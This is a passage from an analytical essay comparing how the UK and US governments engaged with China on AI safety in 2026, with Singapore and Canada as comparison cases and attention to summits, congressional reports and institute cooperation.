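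Trump and Xi have also put effort into their personal relationship. Xi met Trump at Shenzhen airport in November, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. When reporters asked Trump before the trip about disagreements in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there," but his Commerce Department tightened its chip rules the same day. In Shenzhen he called AI almost entirely positive but said people had to be careful with it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. That view leaves room for talks about AI's dangers, but he rejected international rules in the same speech.

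Congress is pushing against cooperation. In a report dated 20 November 2026, the day after the Shenzhen summit, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later had to pay to deal with the consequences. The committee found that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy, partly because no American open-weight model could compete at the same price. It also claimed that much of China's apparent progress came from copying American models. A CAISI official who proposed a project with a Chinese institute would have to defend it to politicians who had just read this report. Trump doesn't have this problem when he meets Xi, because he leads the party that would otherwise attack him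 for it.

Britain's record is steadier, since governments of both main parties have talked to Beijing about AI safety. Singer cites the commentator Sam Hogg, who divides recent British policy towards China into a "Golden Era" of openness, an "Alarm Era" of fear about security, and a "Shaping Era" in which only the hard questions remain. AI safety fits the "Shaping Era", because disputes over spying have made anything more ambitious than talks risky for ministers. A British prime minister also has less to offer Xi in a private deal than an American president. This may be why Burnham is seeking his AI safety agreement through the G20, where chairing the group gives Britain some influence.

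### Singapore and Canada as comparisons

Singapore relies on American technology too. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed an American licence to send advanced AI chips there, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. It also uses Chinese technology openly. Its flagship language model, Sea-Lion, is built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Even Japan, a close American ally, has helped pay for models based on Qwen and DeepSeek.

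Singapore also depends on the US, but it has hosted Chinese and Western testers and helped them write a common research agenda. It has less to lose than Britain, because it isn't in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance and its institute didn't get early access to Mythos. This suggests that UK AISI's caution comes less from general reliance on American technology than from the particular secrets it holds. But the meetings in Singapore were for publishable work, and British staff took part without any known objection from Washington, so Britain could host a similar meeting.

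Canada is more like Britain, since it is in the Five Eyes, has a government AI safety institute and has no lead over China to defend. Yet its public commitments on AI security focus on its allies, which suggests that lacking a lead may not be enough to make a country open to technical work with China. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, brought together "like-minded" ministers on 18 September 2026 to strengthen cooperation on AI safety, and Prime Minister Mark Carney signed an international call for control of frontier models three days later. Canada and Britain also plan to work towards compatible security standards, The St Kitts Nevis Observer reports.

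The cases of Singapore and Canada suggest that alliances and shared secrets are a better explanation than technical rivalry, at least for Britain. But they are only two countries, and they differ in many other ways. For example, Singapore has long made itself useful to both China and the West, and Canada's choices may partly reflect its own disputes with Beijing.

### Did the gap narrow or reverse in 2026?

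The lead in formal government talks with China has passed from the US to Britain and back. The US met China in Geneva in May 2024, a year before Britain held its dialogue in Beijing. The US then let its talks lapse, so for about 16 months Britain had the more recent contact and deserved its reputation as the more open of the two. The US regained the lead in September 2026, when Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue. Britain has no comparable dialogue with China endorsed by both countries' leaders, and its private forum on cyberattacks isn't known to cover AI.

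The UK and US never differed much in their technical work with China. UK AISI is slightly ahead because its staff took part in work in Singapore, though as individuals.

The difference in tone has narrowed because both countries have shifted. CAISI went from testing Chinese models for party propaganda to publishing a joint assessment with UK AISI that contains no political test. Britain's cyber agency named China in November as the country best placed to attack with AI. British officials may still find it easier than Americans to propose a meeting with Chinese testers, since they face no equivalent of the House committee's report, but they haven't publicly proposed one so far.
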